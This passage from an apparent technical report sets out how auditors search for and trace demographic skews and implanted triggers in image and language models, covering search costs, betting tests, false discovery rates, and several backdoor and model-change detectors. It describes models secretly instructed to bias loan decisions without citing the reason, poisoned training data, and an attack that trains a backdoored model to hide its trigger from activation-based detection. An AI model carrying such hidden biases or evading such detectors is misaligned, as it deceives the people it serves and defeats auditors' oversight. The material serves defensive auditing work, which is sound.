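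Neumark gives two reasons to care about the average preference instead. He knows of no legal writing that treats a decision based on a group's variability as discrimination. More importantly, a preference should carry over to other applicants, while a gap due to spread depends on the quality of the applications in the study. Neumark and Rich doubt that such a gap reflects employers' dislike of uncertain applicants, because the minority had the larger spread in only about half of their estimates.

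The gap in pass rates shows what happens to people whose applications resemble the ones tested. A company that wants to know whether its screening tool harms applicants should measure this gap on applications as varied as the ones it receives. The average preference shows whether the model rates a group lower on average, which is more relevant to an auditor checking whether a trigger has changed how the model rates that group.

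Unequal spreads would usually cause less bias if the test applications matched the real ones, although Neumark and Rich argue that they would cause none. If the average application is one unit below the bar and quality has a standard deviation of 2 units, the false gap in the first example shrinks from 5.3 points to 0.8.

### Counting people in neutral images

The objection matters less for audits that count who appears in neutral images. These audits have no applicants, and the share of women is itself the outcome. If a trigger raises that share from 40% to 60%, users see more women, whatever happened inside the model. Refusals are an exception, because refusing a request is a yes-or-no decision.

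Variability can still mislead an auditor about how widely a trigger's effect applies. A word that merely makes the model's choice of gender more random might raise the share of women from 5% to 15% in pictures of mechanics and lower it from 95% to 85% in pictures of nurses. An auditor who tested only mechanics would report a skew towards women, so the base prompts should include both some that normally produce mostly men and some that normally produce mostly women.

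## Searching for an unknown trigger

All the tests so far start with a suspected trigger. An auditor may have only a general worry that some word or combination of words changes how a model depicts or treats people, and must then search many candidates to find it.

### What a search costs

An auditor who tests 1,000 harmless words at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 words has to pass at 0.005%. In the sample-size formula, the 1.96 that comes from the significance level rises to 4.06, and the number of outputs per test roughly triples:

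*(4.06 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 3.1*

Most of the work comes from having to run 1,000 tests instead of one. The 1,000 words also form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift in an independent design with rates near 50%.

| Candidates | Significance level for each | Outputs per test | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5% | 8,720 | 8,720 |
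| 1,000 words | 0.005% | about 26,600 | about 27 million |
| 499,500 pairs | 0.00001% | about 42,300 | about 21 billion |

The last row only compares prompts that contain both words with prompts that contain neither. Testing whether the two words interact would take four times as many outputs.

Comparing every word with one large shared set of control outputs cuts the 27 million to about 7 million. But if that set happens to be skewed, it biases all 1,000 comparisons in the same direction.

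Large skews take far fewer outputs to find. For a 30-point shift, all these figures fall by a factor of 100, to about 270,000 outputs for the words and 210 million for the pairs. An auditor with a moderate budget can therefore search a long list of single words for a large skew, but can't test every pair.

### Where candidates come from

An auditor can draw test prompts from a log of what users type. If a share *f* of prompts contain the trigger, the chance that none of *n* random prompts contains it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *f*. For a word that occurs in one prompt in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

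An auditor needs to see a trigger more than once to detect it. In the earlier example of a 50-point shift, detection took 12 images with the trigger in the prompt. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least 12 such prompts from the log, the auditor would need to draw about 18 ÷ *f* prompts, or 182,000, and would still have to notice which word the 12 had in common. It is more efficient to take only the vocabulary from the log and generate as many outputs as each word requires.

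Logs also show how many users a trigger would affect. But outside auditors rarely have a company's logs, and even a large log contains few examples of any particular combination of words. If two unrelated words each occur in 1% of prompts, they occur together in only 0.01%.

Another source of possible triggers is a list of sensitive topics. CrowdStrike found its results this way, with only 121 versions of a phrase. A short list needs little correction for multiple tests, and the auditor has a reason to expect an effect before seeing the data. But a list of sensitive words would miss possible triggers that seem ordinary, such as "someone" or "cinematic".

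Auditors can also give a language model examples of the task and ask it to list candidate triggers, which costs almost nothing and may turn up features that a person might overlook.

### An automated search

Arcuschin and colleagues built their audit of hiring, loan and university decisions as an automatic search of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The program sorts the applications for a task into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each group. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 and lists features that might sway a biased reader. It never sees the audited model's decisions.
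2. For each feature, a second model writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or reverses it. To change the apparent gender, it might replace "Neil" with "Neila". A third model rejects features whose two versions also differ in other ways, which removed 42% of those it checked.
3. The audited model decides on both versions of 200 applications and writes out its reasoning. The sample grows at each later stage, up to the full set of 1,336 to 2,500 applications.
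4. After each stage, the program applies McNemar's test. It stops testing a feature if the evidence is already very strong, or if the feature has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance on the current trend.
5. The program also drops any feature that the model openly cites as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant answers, because the search is for influences that the model doesn't mention.

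Checking results repeatedly also causes false alarms. If an auditor checks an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, which come from clinical trials and require much stronger evidence early on. For an ordinary 5% test, their formula requires a p-value below about 0.0001 after a quarter of the data and below about 0.006 after half. They also divided the 5% by the number of features tested.

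Stopping early reduced the number of pairs per feature by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, from an estimated $7,500 to $5,000. The o3 model's suggestions cost $1.19 of that. Nearly all the money went on writing the paired applications and getting decisions on them, so a longer list of ideas adds little to the cost until the auditor tests them.

The seven models produced 52 findings in total.

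| Task | Features entering the search | Findings, all models | Size of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 90 | 23 | 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Loans | 152 | 18 | 1.5 to 6.0 points |
| University admissions | 79 | 11 | 2.6 to 6.0 points |

Of the 52 findings, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favour women or minority groups. The search often tested the same trait in several ways, so these findings represent fewer than 46 separate biases. In hiring, for example, six differently worded features all concerned gender. Earlier researchers had already found by hand gender and race effects in the same résumés, so these results mainly confirm that the search works.

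The other six findings were less predictable. Three models favoured loan applications in good English, two favoured a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. To test whether any foreign language would help, Arcuschin and colleagues tried four other models with 200 pairs per language. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed it by −2.5 to +2 points. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests that the models respond to the ethnicity that Spanish implies, but none of these effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

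Auditors need to compare small effects from such a search with the effects of harmless features. In a rerun on Gemma 3 12B, making an applicant appear Black raised the acceptance rate by 2.0 to 2.3 points, depending on how the second model worded the applications. Mentioning Microsoft Office raised it by 1.2 to 2.2 points, and mentioning a willingness to relocate raised it by 2.2 to 3.1. An auditor who looked only at the effect of race couldn't tell that an effect of that size was ordinary for that model.

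One run of the search is not enough to find every effect. In five runs on loan decisions with the same model, the search found a gender effect every time, effects of English and tone four times, and an effect of ethnicity only twice. No two runs found an effect in opposite directions.

### The features that the search discards

An audit for demographic skew should keep the features that the model openly cites. In hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, several times more than any of the 52 findings. The search discarded this feature because the model cited English in 79% of its answers, but an openly stated preference for good English can still disadvantage immigrants.

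This filter removed most of the candidates, including 59 of the 90 features for GPT-4.1's hiring decisions. Another 25 of those 90 did not reach significance, and six remained. In loan decisions, the filter removed one feature about ethnicity for four of the seven models, so the lack of a finding doesn't mean that those four treated ethnic groups equally. Arcuschin and colleagues describe the discarded features as significant, but their program can drop a feature before testing it, so the number with real effects is unknown.

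The filter affects some models more than others. On one feature related to race, 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary answers mentioned race, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok had only three findings, partly because its answers mention demographics so often. In loan decisions, its answers sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the filter could misclassify as a stated reason.

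### The test with secretly biased models

To check whether the search could find a known bias, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B hidden instructions to approve every loan applicant with a certain feature, reject every applicant with the opposite one, and never mention the feature. They did this for 20 features in both directions, making 40 secretly biased versions. In another 40 versions, they told the model to state its preference openly.

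The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and got the direction right for each one it found. It also correctly discarded all 40 open biases. The six it missed had significant effects, but the filter removed them because it wrongly classified the model as having cited the feature. An auditor who didn't use the filter would have caught those six too.

The result gives little evidence about finding an unknown trigger, because all 20 features came from the list the search had already generated. The test therefore measured how well the program confirms a bias once it has the right candidate. The biases were also extreme. An instruction to "always approve" or "always reject" should produce a far larger effect than the 1.5 to 6 points in the main results.

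The method's main limit, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can find only features that the o3 model proposes. The model proposes features that might plausibly influence a decision, so it is good at listing human prejudices, but an attacker can choose a trigger with no plausible connection to the outcome. A model reading a sample of image prompts would have no reason to suggest that "doctor" and "reading" together change a person's skin colour. The search also varies one feature at a time, so it could detect such a pair only if one of the words had some effect alone.

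### Testing by betting

The staged thresholds require the auditor to decide in advance how much data the full audit will use. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that lets the auditor check after every output and stop at any time, without a planned total.

The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each matched pair before seeing it. Suppose the bet is half the current wealth, and it wins if the output with the trigger shows a woman and the one without it shows a man. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, the opposite result halves it, and a pair that agrees leaves it unchanged. In general:

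*new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × difference)*

Here the difference is 1, −1 or 0. If the trigger has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the wealth *ever* reaching 20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop and report an effect as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how often they looked.

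Eight wins in a row would be enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, above the required 20. With one loss among the discordant pairs, it takes ten wins. For 1,000 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises the required wealth to 20,000 for each. Reaching that takes 25 wins in a row, about three times as many as for a single candidate, and the ordinary formula gives the same tripling.

The auditor doesn't have to guess the direction of the effect. In the method of Chugg and colleagues, the bet starts at zero and adjusts after each result. It grows as one direction becomes more common, up to half the wealth in either direction. Wealth grows faster when the true shift is larger, and halving the shift makes the expected wait a little more than four times as long.

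Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on models that predict outcomes from credit, census and insurance data. They compared it with an ordinary test that the auditor repeats after each new batch of data. Without a correction, the repeated test sometimes finished sooner than betting, but its false-alarm rate was very high. With a correction that halves the significance level for each new batch, it usually took longer. They did not compare betting with other tests designed for early stopping, such as the staged thresholds, so it isn't clear which would be faster in a search.

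When testing a generator, the auditor can check whether a shift is larger than some tolerance, such as 5 points, rather than whether it differs from zero. Ordinary words often have small effects, so a test against zero would eventually flag many of them. To test against a tolerance, the auditor subtracts it from the difference before each bet, splits the starting wealth equally between the two directions, and stops when either half has grown to 40 times its starting value.

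The test also stays valid if the model changes during the audit, so it suits commercial services, which may change without notice. If a skew appears after an update, the wealth starts to grow then.

The wealth from betting on a harmless word usually never reaches the target, so the auditor still needs to limit the number of outputs tested for each word. Dropping a word whose wealth is low doesn't increase false alarms. The auditor can therefore shift outputs from unpromising words to promising ones at any time during the search, as long as each word's target stays the same.

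### Learning from many candidates with few outputs each

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. A search that ends with a confirmation test can tolerate some false alarms, as long as most of the flagged candidates have real effects. The relevant measure is then the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged candidates that have no effect.

Economists have used this idea to find out which employers discriminate. Most résumé experiments send each employer only about four applications, far too few to judge that employer separately. Kline and Walters (2021) showed in *Reasonable Doubt* that combining the results from all employers makes each employer's result easier to interpret. An employer who calls back both White applicants and neither Black applicant probably did so by chance if hardly any employers discriminate, but discrimination is a much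 more likely explanation if many do.

In an experiment with 2,305 job openings, an estimated 17% of employers discriminated against Black applicants, and did so heavily. Of the employers who called back both White applicants and neither Black applicant, at least 85% discriminated, according to the most flexible analysis. A simpler model of the same data gave 62%, so the strength of the evidence depends a lot on the statistical assumptions.

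Kline and Walters then used the simpler model to calculate how well a regulator could identify individual employers who discriminate. The regulator would flag an employer only if the probability of discrimination was at least 80%. With four applications per employer, this rule would flag almost no employers. With ten, it would catch about 7.5% of the employers who discriminate and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the others. It could catch about 10% if the Black applicants had the better résumés.

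For every 1,000 employers, that means about 13 correct flags, fewer than two wrong ones, and more than 150 employers who discriminate but go undetected. Flagging every employer with a result significant at the 1% level in the four-application design would produce more flags, but most would be wrong.

The later experiment by Kline and colleagues collected far more evidence on each company, up to eight applications for each of 125 jobs. To decide which of the 108 companies to flag, they calculated a q-value for each, which estimates the false discovery rate if the auditor flags that company and all those with stronger evidence:

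*q-value = p-value × share of candidates with no effect ÷ share with a p-value at least this small*

The share of candidates with no effect is unknown, but large p-values give an upper limit because they come mostly from those candidates. Here the limit was 39%. The 23rd company on the list had a p-value of 0.0257, so its q-value was 0.0257 × 0.39 ÷ (23 ÷ 108), or about 0.047. If all 23 companies are flagged, about one should therefore be a mistake. At most three of them would have passed with the Bonferroni correction.

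The method was much less successful for gender, flagging only one company. Gender gaps varied more between companies than racial gaps did, but most were close to zero.

### Treating words as employers

To apply this to a generator, the auditor treats each candidate word as an employer and each base prompt as a job application. Suppose the auditor tests 500 words with 100 matched pairs each, and 20% of the pairs are discordant. Chance alone gives the measured effects a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If their actual standard deviation is 6 points, the auditor can estimate the true variation between words by subtracting the variances:

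*√(6² − 4.5²) ≈ 4 points*

Real differences account for 4² ÷ 6², or about 44%, of the variance in the measured effects. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero, the best estimate for a word with a measured effect of 12 points is about 5 points. Ranking words by their unadjusted effects makes the top of the list look much more alarming than it is.

With an implanted trigger, one word would have a very large effect and the others almost none, so the effects would not follow a bell curve. The adjustment would then shrink a true 50-point effect to about 22 points. The word would still stand out, but the auditor should measure its effect again with new outputs instead of relying on the adjusted figure.

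Controlling the false discovery rate helps less when triggers are rare. If only one of 1,000 tested words has an effect, its p-value must be about 0.00005 to reach a q-value of 5%, the same threshold as the Bonferroni correction. The method is more useful for learned skews, where dozens of words may each shift the output a little.

An auditor of a generator can retest a suspicious word by generating as many new outputs as the budget allows. Auditors of employers have less freedom to do this, because sending hundreds of applications to one small employer would reveal the experiment.

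### A two-stage search for a pair of words

An auditor can often avoid testing all 499,500 pairs, because the words in a composite trigger may each have some effect alone, as "professor" and "cinematic" did. The auditor first tests single words, then tests pairs of those that seemed most suspicious.

Suppose a certain feature appears in 15% of an unaltered reference model's images, whatever words the prompt contains. Someone has altered a copy so that the feature appears in 75% of images when the prompt contains two particular words, and in 30% when it contains only one of them. The auditor has 1,000 candidate words, including these two.

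In the first stage, the auditor generates 200 images per word from each model, all in different scenes, ranks the words by the difference between the models, and keeps the top 20. Each of the two trigger words has about a 97% chance of being among those 20.

In the second stage, the auditor generates new images from prompts that contain each of the 190 pairs of these 20 words, each word alone, or none of them. The primary test is whether the words in each pair interact more in the altered model than in the reference model, with a Bonferroni correction for 190 tests. With 300 images per model in each condition, the chance of detecting the true pair is about 84%.

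| Search | Candidates | Images for each | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1,000 words | 400 | 400,000 |
| Second stage | 190 pairs, 20 single words and prompts with none | 600 | about 127,000 |
| Testing every pair instead | 499,500 pairs | 600 | about 300 million |

The two stages together have nearly an 80% chance of finding the trigger, using less than a five-hundredth of the images the table shows for testing every pair. Testing every pair would need even more images than that, because it would require a much stricter significance level.

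The second stage must use new images because the first stage selects words that scored high by chance as well as real triggers. At least 18 of the 20 words it keeps are harmless. On average, these would show a difference of about 9 points between the models in the first stage, because the auditor picked the highest of many random results. Their average difference would be close to zero in new images, but reusing the first set would carry the spurious 9 points into the final test.

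The search depends on both words having a noticeable effect alone, but in the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, "president" alone had an effect of about 10 points and "writing" almost none. In this design, a word like "president" would make the top 20 about three times in four, while a word like "writing" would make it hardly more often than a harmless word.

To find such a pair, the auditor can combine each of the 20 words with all 1,000 candidates, not just with each other. That gives 19,790 pairs, or about 12 million images at the same sample size. A first pass with 20 images per pair from each model would take about 790,000 images, and the auditor could then test only the strongest pairs properly on new images.

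If neither word has any effect alone, the first stage is useless. The auditor could put several candidates in the same prompt. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, so covering all 499,500 pairs would take at least 11,100 different prompts, each with enough images to show a shift. But the model may ignore some of the words, or draw a scene so cluttered that the labeller can't tell who is in it. An auditor with access to the model's weights can instead look for signs of a trigger inside the model.

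## Narrowing the search and tracing the cause

Detection tools can shorten the search for a trigger. Some need only prompts and outputs, while others require access to token probabilities, the model's weights or the training data. Once the auditor has found a skew, they need further comparisons to work out its cause.

### Tools that need only prompts and outputs

Many implanted triggers cause visible mismatches between an image and its prompt. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for these mismatches in two steps. First, a language model lists the objects in the prompt, a vision-language model lists the objects in the image, and the program compares the lists. Second, the program removes from the prompt some of the objects that the generator drew correctly, generates five new images and checks whether the mismatch persists. If the prompt mentions a dog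 and every version produces a cat, the program flags the prompt.

The test covered eight attacks on Stable Diffusion, none of them demographic. Each attack replaced one object with another, pasted in a patch, changed the style or always produced the same picture. On average, the program caught 95.4% of prompts with a trigger and wrongly flagged 15.1% of normal ones. Without the second step, it flagged 93% of normal prompts.

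A 15% false-alarm rate is a problem when triggers are rare. Suppose an auditor runs the program on 30,000 logged prompts, three of which contain the trigger. The program would probably flag all three, along with about 4,500 harmless ones. This would leave the auditor with about a seventh as many prompts to examine, but it wouldn't identify the trigger.

Both steps would probably miss a demographic skew. The program treats two descriptions as equivalent if one is a typical example of the other, so "woman" in the image would probably count as a match for "professor" in the prompt. Even if it didn't, the program flags an object only when the mismatch almost certainly appears in all five images. In the professor model that Naseh and colleagues altered, 68.5% of images showed a woman, so all five images would show one only about 15% of the time (0.685⁵).

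By the same arithmetic, GPT Image 1.5 would produce five men in five images for the prompt "a human being" about 96% of the time, although nobody is known to have tampered with it. Persistence across images therefore distinguishes strong skews from weak ones, but it does not show whether a skew was implanted or learned.

*AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used Naseh and colleagues' method to implant 17 skews in Stable Diffusion, including one each for gender, race and age. A vision-language model then looked at a few images from a suspicious prompt and listed features that the prompt didn't call for. With ten images, its accuracy was 98.7% for gender, race and age combined and averaged 91.6% across all feature types. With three images, its accuracy fell to 82.4% and 68.1%, respectively.

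The test conditions were favourable because the three demographic skews appeared in 85% to 100% of the altered models' images, and people hand-picked test images that clearly showed the intended feature. The prompts also already contained the triggers, so the program only had to recognise a skew, not find the words that caused it.

The program also ignores any feature whose share is less than 60 percentage points above the expected share. An auditor who expects women in half the images would never detect a skew towards women this way, because even a set showing only women is 50 points above the expected share. The program would also miss the professor skew, which was 59.9 points above the unaltered model's rate. An auditor could lower the threshold and use the program to suggest outcomes to measure, then test those outcomes on new images from matched prompts.

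### Detecting that a model has changed

An auditor can sometimes tell that someone has modified a language model, even without knowing what changes to look for. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared a commercial service with a trusted copy of the model it claimed to run. They sent 25 prompts to both and collected an average of ten completions per prompt from each. The models probably differ if two completions from the same source match at more positions than two from different sources do.

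The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a model had been compressed or given a watermark. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. It could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code by examining how the model continued Wikipedia passages. Training on one subject can therefore leave traces in a model's output on another, which helps an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

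Honest providers also change a model's output, for instance by adjusting the randomness or adding a default system prompt (a hidden instruction that the model receives before the user's request). *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) recalibrated the 2024 test to tolerate such changes. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test had no chance of detecting a provider that secretly answered 10% of them with another model.

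The newer method in *API-TAIL* measures how surprising each response would be if it came from the advertised model and counts the extreme cases. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the same substitution. It probably wouldn't detect a demographic skew, because a story about a female doctor instead of a male one is not surprising enough to count as extreme.

Token probabilities allow a much more sensitive test. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of its reply. They averaged the log-probabilities for each of two periods and compared the averages. They also shuffled the readings between the periods to see how large a difference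 chance alone would produce.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. The new method was much less sensitive to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one small model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

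Chauvin and colleagues spent more than four months monitoring 189 commercial endpoints, which are access points for particular models. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they could not share details.

The method can't distinguish a new skew from new hardware, and one of the 37 changes probably affected only how the service displayed tokens. In an audit, it is mainly useful as a cheap way to decide when to repeat the demographic tests. It also gives an approximate date for the change, which helps in tracing the cause. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned these probabilities.

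### Looking inside the model

Access to the weights lets an auditor look for unusual processing before any skewed output appears. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect language model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, with those of a clean public model. The method has three steps:

1. Train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger.
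2. Give both models a large set of new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are.
3. Rank the prompts by this gap. A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something that the clean model had no chance to learn.

The gap also grows for prompts that only resemble the trigger, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. One altered model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group on Harry Potter in general ranked first, although none of its prompts was meant to trigger the quotes.

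Across eight altered models, prompts with the trigger had gaps 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal. The lowest figure came from a model with a composite trigger, which favoured redistribution only when users both said they worked for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Related prompts that should not have set it off also had gaps 3.7 standard deviations above normal, so its trigger stood out less clearly than any other model's. The example closest to a demographic skew, a model that answered racist prompts with sexist remarks, reached 10.4 standard deviations.

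These results may be better than an auditor could expect in practice. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method also fails if the clean model has learned the same skew.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter trigger by training the altered model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The strongest version of this training pushed the Harry Potter group down to 86th place, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide a trigger this way and keep it working. This is less reassuring for demographic skews, because a milder version dropped the group to 31st place and the trigger still worked 48% of the time. That could be enough for an attacker who wants to shift a percentage rather than control every output.

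Microsoft's 2026 Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, it prompts a language model to output poisoned training examples the model has memorised, then checks candidate triggers for unusual output probabilities and attention patterns, which show how strongly the model links one word to another. The scanner therefore depends on memorisation, but they found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had altered themselves.

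The scanner also works less well when the triggered output varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that it worked on most but not all of six such models. A demographic skew is probably one of these harder cases, because the affected stories share a tendency rather than a fixed phrase.

Detectors for image models can track the steps that turn noise into a picture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, trained a program to predict these steps for ordinary prompts. The program flags a prompt if the actual steps differ too much from the predicted ones. To find the trigger, it replaces one word at a time with a word that carries little meaning and checks whether the steps return to normal. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it classified 96.8% to 99% of prompts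 correctly and identified every trigger word in 89% to 99% of triggered prompts. None of the five attacks was described as demographic.

Another detector, described in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), varies how strongly the prompt influences the picture and measures the model's internal response. Its accuracy averaged 84.8% over five attacks, but was only about 65% for two with natural-sounding triggers, where guessing would give 50%. One of these triggers was the phrase "beautiful cat", and the other was a sentence structure.

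Such figures depend heavily on the test. Both teams also tested an older detector, NaviT2I, on the "beautiful cat" attack. Its accuracy was 94.8% in the test by Li, Liu and colleagues and 61.2% in that by Li, Li and colleagues. The two tests used different prompts and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion. Before relying on a detector, an auditor should therefore measure its performance on a planted control, a skew of known size added to a copy of the model under audit.

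Internal signs of a trigger also don't show which part of the model produces the skew. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switched to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. The study broke their activations down into features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of input. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed the switch. An auditor who suspects that a feature causes a skew should therefore disable that feature and measure the outcome again.

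### Screening the training data

An auditor can find a pair of trigger words from the training data without generating any images. The captions of Naseh and colleagues' poisoned images didn't mention the unwanted feature, so the auditor has to look for it in the images themselves. After labelling every training image once for the feature, the auditor can compare how often it appears when the caption contains both words, only one, or neither. Labelling 200,000 training images covers every pair of words that occurs in the captions, whereas testing 499,500 pairs in the earlier example required generating about 300 million images.

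The auditor still has to correct for the number of pairs. But if most of the captions containing a particular pair of words came from 400 poisoned images, the feature would appear in nearly all of those images, and the pair would be easy to spot. The method is much harder to apply to collections of billions of images, and it requires the auditor to choose which features to label.

Reading the training data would not reveal the attack by Cho and colleagues, because the texts never mention the targeted group. The researchers suggest screening such data with a score based on an approximate relationship called log-linearity:

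*log-probability of a response ≈ direction of the instruction · position of the prompt and response*

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. One list represents the hidden instruction given to the model that wrote the text, and the other represents the prompt and the text. A story written under that instruction may reflect it only slightly, but the effects of thousands of such stories can add up during training.

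An auditor could use this relationship by measuring how much more probable each text in a dataset becomes when a model receives the suspected instruction. An unusually high average would be suspicious. The auditor needs a list of stereotypes to test, so this method could miss an unexpected one. Cho and colleagues found that screening based on log-linearity only partially detected the contamination, so a dataset that passes may still be contaminated.

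### From a skew to its cause

The same skew can have different causes. Matsuoka points out that the original developer could implant a hidden behaviour, but so could someone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model, or who contaminates its training data. The behaviour may also come from a system prompt or from documents that the model retrieves, in which case the weights may be untouched.

The first comparison should establish whether the skew is in the model or in the product around it. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the same prompts on a private copy without a system prompt. A skew that appears only in the company's app probably comes from a system prompt, a filter or hidden rewriting of the user's request. With image models, hidden rewriting sometimes puts words in the picture that the user never typed, as happened with DALL·E 2.

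Comparing versions of the model then shows when the skew appeared. If the skew persisted once it appeared, a developer with 64 saved copies from the relevant period can find the first skewed one by testing about six, halving the range each time. The developer can then check what changed just before that copy. Outside auditors rarely have such copies, but a log of probability changes may still narrow down the date.

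Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model shows whether the skew came from the later training. Haselhorst and colleagues used this comparison to study censorship. For prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics, the gap between the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the version trained to follow instructions was five standard deviations above normal. They found no such gap in Llama 2. They conclude that Qwen's later training caused the gap, but that the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it.

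If auditors suspect particular training examples, the strongest test is to retrain the model without them. If the skew disappears, those examples caused it, provided that removing a similar number of random examples doesn't have the same effect. Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer might repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, though the result may differ from that of fully retraining the original.

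No single finding settles the question, but some are more likely under one explanation than another.

| Finding | Explanation it favours | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary pair of words has a large effect, and each word alone has almost none | Implanted | Ordinary training data can also contain odd combinations |
| Training images with the feature share a source, and their captions never mention it | Implanted | One photographer or website could produce the same pattern by accident |
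| The skew appears after fine-tuning on data that seems unrelated to it | Implanted or learned | Contaminated data can look harmless, and harmless data can have side effects |
| Several independently built models have the same skew | Learned | They may share contaminated data |
| The skew follows a known imbalance in the training data and extends to related words | Learned | An attacker can choose a broad topic and a familiar stereotype |
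| The skew appears in the app but not in the model alone | Developer's adjustment | Someone may have tampered with the system prompt |
| Demographic words that the user didn't type appear in the picture | Developer's adjustment | It shows that something added the words, not who approved it |

Auditors also need to consider how common each cause is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 100 skews of a certain kind is implanted, and that a finding is ten times as likely for an implanted skew as for any other. Among skews with that finding, about 9% would be implanted:

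*(0.01 × 10) ÷ (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 9%*

A second finding of the same strength would raise this to about 50%, but only if the two are independent. Two findings from the same batch of images usually aren't.

### What evidence of intent would require

To show intent, an investigator needs evidence about people as well as the model. Records of changes to the data, weights and system prompt can show who made and approved a change, but this is not enough, because someone could have added unbalanced images out of carelessness. Messages, instructions or test results may show that those people knew what the change would do.

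A planned change to a model isn't necessarily malicious, as the adjustments to DALL·E 2 and Gemini show, and it can have effects that nobody planned. An investigator therefore has to ask whether someone intended the particular effect, as well as whether they intended to change the model.

Incidents involving xAI's chatbot Grok show how much tracing a cause depends on internal records. Chauvin and colleagues note that users of the social network X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update. An audit of the outputs could not have distinguished sabotage from a mistake, because from outside all three were changes to a system prompt.

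Matsuoka proposes levels of evidence to distinguish these claims. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers implant the behaviour, which proves only that it is possible. At the next level, a released model shows the behaviour, but nobody has established malicious intent. A confirmed incident requires a verified malicious model or component, or real harm through the mechanism in question. CrowdStrike's findings about DeepSeek-R1 fit the middle level because they show the model treated some groups differently, but not that anyone planned it.

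## What a clean result shows and what audits cannot find

An audit that finds no significant difference does not show that the model has no skew. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the trigger had no effect. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) points out that a p-value can count against that assumption but never in its favour. A small audit will usually produce unsurprising data whether or not the trigger has an effect. With 200 matched pairs, a fifth of them discordant, an auditor has only a 16% chance of detecting a true 3-point shift.

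Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly mentioned that the study might have missed a real one.

The same model can look heavily skewed or clean, depending on the test. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied simple classifiers that predict a demographic trait from a language model's activations. In one example, the classifier separates the genders perfectly when every sentence mentions gender. With a hundred sentences that rarely mention it, the classifier scores 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. They argue that an auditor should call such a result "underpowered", not "unbiased".

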